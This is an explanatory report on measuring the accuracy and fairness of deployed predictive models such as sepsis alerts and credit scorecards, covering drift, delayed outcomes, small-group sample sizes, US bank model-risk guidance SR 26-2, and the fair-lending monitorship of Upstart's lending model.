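# Evidence standards for the performance and fairness of learning systems after deployment

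## What can be measured once a model is in use

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of a system's inputs, outputs and results once it is in use. It matters most for predictive models, which learn from past cases to estimate things like how likely a borrower is to default or a patient to fall seriously ill. Developers test these models on past cases before releasing them. After release, the people a model scores may differ from those in the tests, the outcome it predicts may become more or less common, and the model itself may change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found broad agreement that measurement should continue after release, but few settled methods for doing it.

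A lender and a hospital have each used a risk score for a year. The lender's model estimates every applicant's probability of defaulting within twelve months. The hospital's model estimates every inpatient's probability of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts the nurse when the probability passes a threshold. A sceptic wants proof from both that the score is still accurate and that it works as well for one group of people as for another. Both can provide a complete log of inputs and scores. The hospital can also report what happened to nearly every patient, but the lender can't do the same for its borrowers because only the loans from the first days have run for twelve months.

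The US health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025), reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% checked accuracy, 74% checked for bias and 79% did some evaluation after implementation, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news outlet. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports lower figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their models in 2024, at 70.7% for accuracy and 56.9% for bias. None of these figures shows what the checks found. Evaluation after deployment may be less common among the makers of the tools. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came with a plan for surveillance after deployment.

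### Locked models and models that keep learning

Validation means checking whether a model does its intended job well enough, before first use and again later. Monitoring supplies much of the evidence for the later checks. The most direct of these compares a model's outputs with what later happened. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, revised in April 2026, calls this "outcomes analysis."

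What a year of records can prove depends on whether the model changed during that year. In a locked model, the parameters (the fitted numbers that turn inputs into a score) stay fixed until the maker releases a new version, so every case in the log is evidence about the same model. In a continually learning system, new data change the parameters during use, through either scheduled retraining or automatic learning, and the two call for different evidence. With scheduled retraining, a team refits the model every month or quarter. Each version has a date, and someone can test it against the old one and reject it. With automatic learning, software adjusts the parameters as cases arrive, and no one checks the change before the next prediction.

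Automatic learning is attractive because the model can respond to a change on the next batch of cases. Dolin and colleagues grant this but raise three objections. The method needs a steady supply of recorded outcomes, which in medicine come late and cost money. It leaves no stable version for a regulator to reproduce. And the updates can fit random noise, so that accuracy falls without anyone noticing, possibly more for groups with few patients in the data. They favor a rival approach, statistical testing at set points, but the problem with versions exists whether or not one agrees with them, because the average accuracy over a year of a model that changed every day doesn't describe any version that was in use.

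Even a locked model may depend on a component that changes. The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a body of national device regulators, lists several risks after deployment, including a loss of performance when an outside company changes a general-purpose model built into the device.

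### Measures of accuracy

Suppose the hospital scored 10,000 patients in the year and 500 of them (5%) developed sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flagged (400 of 500, or 80%). Specificity is the share of unaffected patients it did not flag (8,550 of 9,500, or 90%). Positive predictive value, the measure a nurse notices, is the share of alerts that were correct. It was only about 30% (400 of 1,350), despite the much higher sensitivity and specificity.

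All three figures change when the threshold changes, even if the model stays the same. A lower threshold catches more cases of sepsis but produces more false alarms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that doctors should set the threshold by weighing the harm of each type of error. Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Operating extensively on every patient whose estimated risk is above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that was needed. A hospital's sensitivity figure is of little use if the hospital doesn't report the threshold or changed it during the period measured.

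AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.0. AUROC measures only the order of the probabilities, so changing their size without changing their order has no effect on it. The ovarian model had an AUROC of 0.91, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change this figure, although doctors who followed the new numbers would withhold extensive surgery from women who almost certainly had cancer.

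Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a sepsis model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a score of 10% will develop sepsis. The crudest check compares the sum of all the scores, which is the expected number of cases, with the observed number. If the scores sum to 400 but 500 patients develop sepsis, the model underestimates risk overall. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a careful check plots predicted against observed frequency across the whole range of scores. A lender may set interest rates from the predicted probability of default, in which case poor calibration costs it money even when the model ranks borrowers very well. If defaults rose across the board, calibration would probably worsen before ranking did, because the riskier borrowers would still be the riskier ones.

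### Three measures of fairness, and a conflict

The sceptic's question about groups has several answers because "works equally well" can mean several things. Suppose the lender's score takes only two values, 50% and 5%, and the lender approves every application, so it sees every outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 900 | 900 |
| Score of 50% | 300, of whom 150 default | 100, of whom 50 default |
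| Score of 5% | 600, of whom 30 default | 800, of whom 40 default |
| Base rate (share who default) | 20% | 10% |
| Share with the high score | 33% | 11% |
| Repayers with the high score | 150 of 720 (21%) | 50 of 810 (6%) |
| Defaulters with the low score | 30 of 180 (17%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |

The scores are exactly calibrated within each group, since people with a score of 50% default 50% of the time in both groups, and people with a score of 5% default 5% of the time. The model does not meet the standard of equal selection rates, because 33% of group A gets the high score, compared with 11% of group B. Error rates are also unequal. Among people who would have repaid, members of group A are more than three times as likely as members of group B to get the high score, while defaulters in group B get the low score far more often than those in group A.

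Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic of the score, and a cleverer model would not generally escape the problem. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation that forces it:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, FPR is the share of repayers whom the model wrongly marks as high risk, and FNR is the share of defaulters whom it misses. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. The formula gives an FPR of 0.25 × 1 × 0.83, or 21%, for group A and 0.11 × 1 × 0.56, or 6%, for group B.

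Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores with any number of values. They replaced equal error rates with two balance conditions. The average score of people who have the outcome should be the same in each group, and the average score of people who don't should also be the same in each group. In the example, defaulters average 42.5% in group A and 30% in group B, which violates the first condition. A score can meet both balance conditions and be calibrated within groups only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. Even nearly meeting all three conditions requires data that nearly fit one of those two cases.

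The dispute behind both papers concerned COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Defenders of the score replied that defendants with the same rating were equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belonged to. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found both claims broadly right. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, some imbalance between the groups was unavoidable.

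Not every gap follows from the theorem. A model may also make more errors in one group because it learned from too few people like them, and a developer can repair that part. But a lender or hospital still has to choose its measure in advance and give a reason. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a study of auditing methods for clinical models, argue that for sepsis the share of missed cases should come first, compared at a fixed rate of alarms, because a missed case can kill within hours. Their experiments on synthetic patients also show that the conflict between measures affects repairs. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 test runs. Recalibrating the score within each group gave better probabilities, but narrowed the gap in only 19.

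Changes in base rates complicate monitoring. If defaults rise in one group but not the other, the gap in error rates can widen even though nobody has changed the model and the score remains calibrated in both groups.

### What drifts, and what shows it

Dolin and colleagues separate three kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. For example, the hospital opens a geriatric ward and sees more old patients, but an old patient with given blood results runs the same risk as before. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter, but the people who have it show the same characteristics as before. In concept drift, the relation itself changes. For the lender, a jump in living costs could make the same income and debts riskier than they were in January.

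The hospital can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, without knowing who fell ill. It can compare this month's patients with those in the original tests, using a standard statistical test for whether two samples come from the same population. A positive result shows that the patients have changed, but not that the score has got worse. If the patients are now older, for example, the model may still handle them well.

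Monitoring inputs alone cannot reliably detect concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis, concludes that detecting it depends on outcome labels, the recorded results used to check predictions. Without labels or an added assumption about how the world has changed, nobody can estimate how much performance has dropped. Practitioners often treat input drift as a warning sign because it tends to occur alongside concept drift, but *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) cautions that either can occur without the other and that their severity can differ. For example, if December's loan applicants looked just like January's but defaulted twice as often, a dashboard that tracked only inputs would show no warning.

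Measuring label shift strictly requires labels, but Dolin and colleagues mention a method that estimates its size from the model's own outputs. In the hospital's table, the model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without, which gives an alert rate of 13.5%. If the alert rate climbs to 17% and those two percentages still hold, sepsis must have doubled from 5% to 10% of patients. But the alert rate would also reach 17% if sepsis stayed at 5% and the false-alarm rate rose to about 14%, and telling the two cases apart requires labels.

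### Waiting for the outcome

How long a label takes to become available depends on the outcome being predicted. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) describes a case's inputs as available at time *n* and its label only at time *n* + *l*, where the lag *l* may vary from case to case. Sepsis becomes apparent within a hospital stay, while readmission within 30 days takes a month to determine. A loan default can take a year or more. The COMPAS data used two-year outcomes, so the record for people scored in 2014 was complete only in 2016.

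When labels are partial, the raw default rate understates how many loans will eventually default. Three months in, the lender can see which borrowers have already defaulted, but those who will default in month ten still appear to be in good standing. Comparing loans at the same age, such as this year's at three months with last year's at three months, removes most of this bias, but the lender still has to guess how many will default in later months.

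Another way round the delay is a substitute label that comes sooner, such as a billing code, a laboratory result or 30-day readmission in place of 90-day. Dolin and colleagues warn that these are noisy and can degrade over time. They can also be wrong for one group in particular. Roy and colleagues recount the best-known case, in which a widely used health model predicted cost as a stand-in for need. Less money had gone on Black patients in the past, so the model gave them lower scores than equally ill white patients, and its overall performance figures gave no hint of it. Anyone who monitored that model against cost would have kept passing it. (Labels carry a further problem once staff act on the score, since treatment can prevent the very outcome that would have confirmed the prediction.)

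Delayed results are a bigger problem for a retrained model than for a locked one. If the lender retrains every month, it is using its thirteenth version by the time all of January's loans have reached twelve months, so the results describe a model it withdrew a year earlier. Results for a locked model arrive just as late but still apply to the model in use.

### Forty outcomes

Even when every label is available, a group may have too few cases to show whether the model performs as well for it as for others. Of the 10,000 patients in the earlier example, 500 developed sepsis. A group that makes up 8% of the patients would have 800 people and, if sepsis is as common there as elsewhere, 40 cases.

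That share is realistic. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses a kidney-injury dataset of 20,413 people, of whom 8% were Black and 2% were Asian.

Sensitivity depends only on the 40 cases, not on the other 760 patients. If the model caught 32 of the 40, its measured sensitivity is 80%, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or about 12 points either way. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. If it caught 28, or 70%, against 81% for everybody else, the gap would be about 11 points. The margin on that difference is nearly 15 points, so the data fit anything from a 4-point advantage for the group to a 26-point disadvantage. A test on a year's data would detect a real 10-point gap only roughly three times in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 150 to 175 cases in the group, or about 40,000 patients overall,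 which is four years of admissions. For a group that makes up 2% of patients, with 10 cases a year, the margin on sensitivity alone is about 25 points.

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended checking a model on new data with at least 100 outcomes and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, think these common minimums can be too low, and calculated that a decent check of one covid-19 model's calibration needed 408 outcomes. They also simulated samples of 100 patients, about 43 of whom had the outcome, from a population in which that model was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate ranged from about 60% to 100% across the samples.

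False alarms are much easier to measure. The group has 760 patients without sepsis, enough to estimate the model's specificity in the group to within about 2 percentage points. The hospital can therefore say with some confidence whether the group has more false alarms, but not whether it has more missed cases, the error that can kill patients.

A finding of "no significant difference between groups" may mean very little. Roy and colleagues list three explanations that would all produce the same printed result: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect a disparity. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling a group that is too small "unresolved" and publishing the raw gap, the counts, the confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. Where harm seems likely in such a group, it suggests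 using other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how staff act on its output.

The burden of proof also matters. The performance test that Dolin and colleagues propose assumes that any loss in performance since release is within a tolerable limit, and raises an alarm only when the data contradict that assumption. With 40 cases, the data will rarely do so. A sceptic would want to reverse the assumption and require the hospital to show that the loss is small. A test on a small group would then fail for lack of evidence, whereas it now passes.

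Pooling several years of cases works for a locked model as long as the patients and their care stay much the same. A hospital that retrains every quarter would go through sixteen versions in the four years needed to collect enough cases, leaving about ten of the group's cases to evaluate each version.

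## How US banks are told to validate and monitor their models

US bank supervisors have advised banks on how to check credit scores since at least 1997. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models of every kind, usually called SR 11-7 after the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, all three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance describes how a bank might check its models but sets no minimum accuracy or timetable, so each bank chooses its own performance limits and how often to test against them.

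### Model risk and effective challenge

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules don't count. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes this definition as narrower than the one from 2011, but it still covers credit scorecards. A scorecard gives an applicant points for things like income, existing debts and missed payments, and the total corresponds to a probability of default. Although a clerk could add up the points by hand, the scorecard counts as a model because statisticians derived the points from past loans.

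Model risk is "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models." Some of it is inherent in the model and grows with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the flaws in its data. The rest depends on how the bank uses the output. The amount of checking a model gets depends on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the model, which a bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank needs the model for, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. A scorecard behind $5 billion of personal loans would warrant rigorous validation. A bank may do little more with a model it considers immaterial than keep it on a list and watch for changes that would make it material.

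The checking should include "effective challenge," meaning critical analysis by people who can get the model changed. They need technical expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. An analyst who shows that a scorecard is wrong but can't make the lending division fix it has not provided effective challenge. The 2011 guidance put more weight on having validators with no stake in the result. The agencies still want "sufficient independence," but now add that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. That is reasonable for a bank with only a few modelers, but it makes an examiner's job harder because rigor is more difficult to assess than organisational structure.

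### The three parts of validation

A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, data and assumptions. For a scorecard, the reviewer might ask why income earns the points it does and whether the loans used to build the scorecard resemble the bank's current loans. Reviewers can't rely much on theory to judge a machine-learning model that nobody can read as an equation, so the agencies also accept measures of interpretability or a comparison with another model.

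Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with real results. A bank can do this as part of development or routine monitoring, or as a separate exercise such as a back-test, which checks past predictions against recorded results. In ongoing monitoring, the bank regularly checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. If the results fall outside the bank's own limits, the bank may correct the output by hand (an "overlay"), recalibrate the model or build a new one.

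Validation normally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need may start using a model earlier if it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and considers safeguards such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

### One scorecard over a year

Suppose a bank starts using a locked scorecard in January and makes 2,000 loans a month with it. The scorecard sorts borrowers into three bands. The figures cover only approved borrowers, because the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have defaulted.

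| Band | Expected share | Observed share in January | Predicted default rate | January loans | Predicted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 10% | 600 | 60 |
| Medium risk | 60% | 55% | 4% | 1,100 | 44 |
| Low risk | 20% | 15% | 1% | 300 | 3 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 5.35% | 2,000 | 107 |

At the end of January the bank has scores but no defaults. Credit-risk teams commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to compare new scores with those in the development data. SR 26-2 doesn't mention it. The formula is a sum over the score bands:

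PSI = Σ (observed share − expected share) × ln(observed share / expected share)

A band adds to the index whether it grows or shrinks, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The high-risk band contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5), or 0.041, the medium band 0.004 and the low-risk band 0.014, for a total of 0.059. The bank's scorecard passes because, by custom, a value below 0.10 means the scores are stable. A value from 0.10 to 0.25 warrants a closer look, and anything higher indicates a major shift.

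These limits are rules of thumb and are not based on statistical significance. The share of high-risk borrowers has risen by half, and a standard chi-squared test would find a shift this large significant with only about 90 loans. With 2,000 loans, there is no real doubt that the mix of borrowers has changed. A PSI limit of 0.10 reflects a judgement that a change of this size is too small to act on.

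More importantly, the PSI formula doesn't include defaults. Suppose living costs jump in February and January's borrowers go on to default at twice the predicted rate in every band. The PSI would still be 0.059, as it would if defaults had halved. AUROC, which measures ranking, wouldn't reveal the problem either. Calculated once the defaults are known, it would be 0.67, slightly higher than the 0.66 expected at the predicted default rates.

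A back-test would catch the problem by comparing the 107 predicted defaults with the actual number. But the prediction covers twelve months, and even the first defaults take about four months to appear because banks usually count a loan as in default only once a payment is 90 days late. Meanwhile, the bank can look for earlier signs. In the table below, the expected figures for April and July assume that 3% of loans like these are normally 30 days late after three months, and that about 35% of first-year defaults occur in the first six months.

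| When | Check on January's loans | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January | PSI | below 0.10 | 0.059 |
| End of April | Loans 30 days late | 60 | 110 |
| End of July | Defaults so far | 37 | 75 |
| End of the following January | Defaults within twelve months | 107 | 214 |

If the scorecard were right and borrowers defaulted independently of one another, the number of defaults would be within about 20 of 107 in 95% of cases. A careful bank would allow a wider margin because a recession hits many borrowers at once, but 214 is far outside the range. The result is less clear in the low-risk band, where six borrowers defaulted and the scorecard predicted three. A count at least that high would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

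The bank also has to calculate its prediction from January's actual mix of borrowers. In the development data, the overall default rate was 4.6%, or 92 defaults per 2,000 loans. If the bank used that figure, the scorecard would seem to have underpredicted defaults by 122, even though 15 of those came from lending to more high-risk people.

By the time the full back-test is ready, the bank has made another 24,000 loans with the same scorecard. The April and July checks come much sooner but rest on weaker assumptions. Some people who are 30 days late catch up, and July's figure could look just as bad if borrowers were defaulting earlier in the year but no more often overall. For models that predict far ahead, the 2011 guidance recommended early-warning measures starting soon after launch, in addition to the full back-test. In SR 26-2, back-testing is one example of outcomes analysis, and the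 bank's approach depends partly on what data it has. A bank that watched only the PSI for a year while waiting for defaults could plausibly claim to be following that guidance.

### A scorecard that recalibrates itself

SR 26-2 applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it covers a self-adjusting scorecard. But the agencies treat recalibration as something people consider after a model has performed badly. They come closest to addressing models that adjust themselves when they say the timing and nature of validation vary with the "frequency and scope of model changes."

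Suppose the same scorecard now recalculates its default probabilities at the end of every month, using the most recent loans with a full twelve months of results. Throughout the first year, it uses only loans made before January. January's 214 defaults enter the calculation no sooner than they enter the back-test, and the probabilities double only then. If living costs have eased by that time, the scorecard will overestimate the risk of new borrowers.

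The monthly changes also weaken the evidence. A back-test of the new version on January's loans would show an almost perfect match, since the software has just fitted it to those loans. A fair test needs later loans, and the bank will have replaced that version long before their results come in. The changes also make the PSI hard to interpret. If "high risk" means any predicted default rate above 7%, doubling the medium band's rate from 4% to 8% moves the whole band into high risk, even though the borrowers are still the same kind of people. The bank could reset the expected shares after each recalibration, but then the PSI might never reach the limit during a slow change over the year.

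A partial remedy, which appears in the 2011 guidance but not in SR 26-2, is to test the original and adjusted models side by side against real outcomes. The bank would keep a frozen copy of January's scorecard, have it score every new applicant without affecting any decision, and later compare both models' predictions with the results.

It is also unclear what effective challenge means when software changes the model overnight. Experts could at least challenge the updating procedure by asking which loans it learns from, how far it can move a probability in one month, and what result would stop it. The bank could also use the safeguards that the agencies suggest for urgent cases, such as limits on the model's use. But the agencies meant those for a temporary period before validation, and a model recalibrated every month is always in that period. If a vendor supplies the score, the bank may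 not receive the code or data, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect it to monitor the model and compare its outputs with outcomes.

### How far the guidance binds a bank

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC aimed its version of the old guidance at banks above $1 billion. A bank below the $30 billion mark may still fall within the new guidance if it relies heavily on complex models or does business outside ordinary community banking. Smaller banks can also expect questions from state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for those agencies had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

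Even a very large bank can depart from SR 26-2, because "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism." A footnote still allows action over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a backstop. The formal change is smaller than it looks, because the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 under which examiners don't criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. In practice, an examiner who objects to a bank relying on the PSI alone can't simply cite SR 26-2. The examiner has to show that the practice is unsafe or unsound, or that it broke a law, and relying on weak statistical evidence may be neither.

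Examiners may also be finding it harder to raise such concerns. In October, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee had urged regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for supervisory criticism. The complaint was about those wider policies and growing AI risks, not SR 26-2 itself.

### Generative AI and the missing request for information

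The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving." A bank's general risk management is supposed to cover them. In its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised to request information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

The request does not seem to have come out. In July, Charles River Associates' *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned, and the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, does not list it. The OCC's one-sentence description is therefore all that is known about its questions.

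This request is easy to confuse with one from March 2021, in which the agencies asked banks how they were using AI and what controls they had, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021). One purpose of the earlier request was to decide whether banks needed clarification from the agencies, according to the CFPB's *Request for information and comment on financial institutions' use of artificial intelligence*. It included questions on "dynamic updating," the agencies' term for AI that changes itself in use. Five years later, SR 26-2 contains no specific advice on dynamic updating.

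In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for "Super Intelligence," its current term for AI. It covers uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may consider whether a bank has adapted its validation to a system's rate of change and its reliance on "continuously updated models." SR 26-2 lacks this consideration. But the OCC (2026) says in a footnote that the framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and that the principles in the April guidance apply to other models. The self-adjusting scorecard therefore falls under the April guidance, which offers less help with validating a model that keeps changing. Neither document creates requirements for banks.

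Meanwhile, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in June that regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations.

### Britain and Canada

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines a model more broadly than US supervisors do. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 allows for qualitative outputs, whereas the US definition requires quantitative estimates. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA expects each of these banks to make a named senior manager responsible for managing model risk, and to assess itself against the statement's principles.

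Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) completed Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods.

A self-adjusting scorecard would count as a model under all three regimes. The PRA's approach is more useful to a supervisor because a bank has to explain the gaps in its own practice and a specific person is accountable for them, but it can't make the evidence arrive any sooner.

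### The argument over a lighter regime

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the new approach in her speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), arguing that supervisors had applied the 2011 guidance to things it was never meant to cover. She wants supervision to concentrate on material financial risks, especially those that could make a bank fail, and worries that guidance can keep smaller banks from using new technology. In July, ICBA's *Fed's Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026) quoted her as adding that what works for large institutions with complex AI "is not appropriate for smaller institutions with less complex AI uses."

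Banks had been asking for something similar. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) called for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" and for training to relieve agency staff of "ungrounded concerns" about AI. Davis Polk reports that many people saw the 2011 guidance as too prescriptive yet unclear on important points. A risk-based approach makes practical sense because a bank may have hundreds of models, and a specialist who spends a week on the annual review of a trivial one has a week less for the scorecard that decides who gets a loan. The OCC likewise presented the change as a way to reduce unnecessary burden.

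Much of the published criticism concerns what the agencies left out. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must work out for themselves how to handle AI, especially agents. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks remain responsible for these risks whatever the guidance covers. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general had asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI. A day later, Harker (2026) took a more relaxed view in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

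The scorecard example supports a narrower complaint, that the agencies dropped the 2011 guidance's few sentences on early warnings and side-by-side tests when they could have kept them without making the rules any more binding. Matching the amount of checking to the risk is sensible, and a large portfolio would put this scorecard near the top of any bank's list. But materiality only establishes that the scorecard needs rigorous monitoring. The bank also needs to know that the PSI doesn't measure defaults, and that a model which recalibrates every month needs a frozen copy for comparison.

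### Customers and the definition of model risk

In 2011 the agencies defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, including financial loss, from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The new definition, in SR 26-2, covers adverse *financial* consequences, and the agencies' examples are all harms to the bank: losses, errors in financial statements and flawed management decisions. SR 26-2 doesn't mention discrimination or fair lending, and the agencies don't suggest checking performance separately for different groups of customers.

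A bank could complete every check in SR 26-2 without finding out whether its scorecard works equally well for everyone. Discrimination in lending remains illegal, though, and the footnote on violations of law still applies. Lenders and regulators also have separate fair-lending tests. On the day it issued the new guidance, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on compliance issues. One question Bowman raised in her speech about any use of AI was whether it directly affects customers, "as with credit determinations."

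A bank could easily miss a problem of this kind in the January loans. Suppose the scorecard is right about most borrowers but predicts twice the true risk for a group that holds 160 of the loans, or 8%. It predicts about nine defaults in the group, and four occur. Members of the group may be paying too much interest, and others like them may have been refused a loan. The scorecard would still pass the bank's back-test, which would compare 107 predicted defaults with 103 actual ones.

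## Discrimination tests on a lender's model and on New York hiring tools

A bank can find an error like that one only if it tests the group separately. Many US lenders test their models for discrimination but seldom publish the results. The fullest public account covers Upstart, an online company whose machine-learning model prices and approves personal loans for partner banks. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examined the model as an independent monitor and issued four public reports between 2021 and 2024, while Upstart continued to update the model.

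In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lending based on education data cost people more if they had attended a historically Black or Hispanic-serving college. Upstart disputed the finding, but it stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group had the same average as the rest. That December, Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint Relman Colfax as a monitor. The firm would look for harm to protected groups and for less discriminatory practices "that maintain the Model's predictiveness" (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). More than three years later, the parties still disagreed about what maintaining predictiveness meant.

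### Proxies for race, sex and age

The monitor tested for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. A lender does this if it uses the characteristic, or a close proxy for it, as an input to a model. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group, when the rule serves no legitimate business need or a less harmful rule would serve the same need. Disparate impact does not require intent to harm.

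Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of the four reports, defines a close proxy as a variable that is useful in the model solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic. A variable can therefore predict who belongs to a group without being a close proxy. The number of months since someone opened their first credit account, for example, is closely related to age, but it may also help predict how reliably the person repays. Some of Upstart's variables could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but the monitor found no sign that this was the main reason they were useful. Lenders often reduce the risk by truncating such variables, so that 120 months and 400 months count as the same. Upstart agreed to truncate some of its less traditional variables further.

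The monitor, Relman Colfax, found no close proxies for race, national origin or sex. But it tested the variables one at a time, and it acknowledged that this method could not detect whether the model combined two individually harmless variables into a proxy for race. This limitation matters more when the model is retrained, because a new version can combine the same inputs in new ways.

### The adverse impact ratio

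To look for disparate impact, the monitor compared approval rates. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Suppose a lender receives these applications:

| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,000 | 340 | 34% |
| White | 4,000 | 1,600 | 40% |

AIR = 34% / 40% = 0.85

The monitor treated a disparity as meaningful only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, which it defined as an AIR below 0.90. This lender's disparity meets both conditions, because its AIR is below 0.90 and its 6-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors, above the usual threshold of two. Approving 20 more Black applicants would raise the AIR to 0.90. With a tenth as many applicants and the same approval rates, the gap would be 1.1 standard errors, so the lender would have no further duty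 under this method.

An employer with the same figures would pass the "four-fifths rule," a rule of thumb from US employment law under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests a problem. In its second report, Relman Colfax justified the stricter limit on the grounds that a credit modeler can change an input and measure the effect on both accuracy and disparity. This is much harder with a typical hiring test, so an employer needs a larger gap to be confident that an alternative would help.

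The ratio is deliberately not adjusted for creditworthiness, because comparing only applicants with similar credit scores would hide any disparity that the scores themselves caused. A low ratio therefore means that the lender should look for a better model, but it doesn't prove discrimination. Relman Colfax found that it was common for at least one group to have a low ratio.

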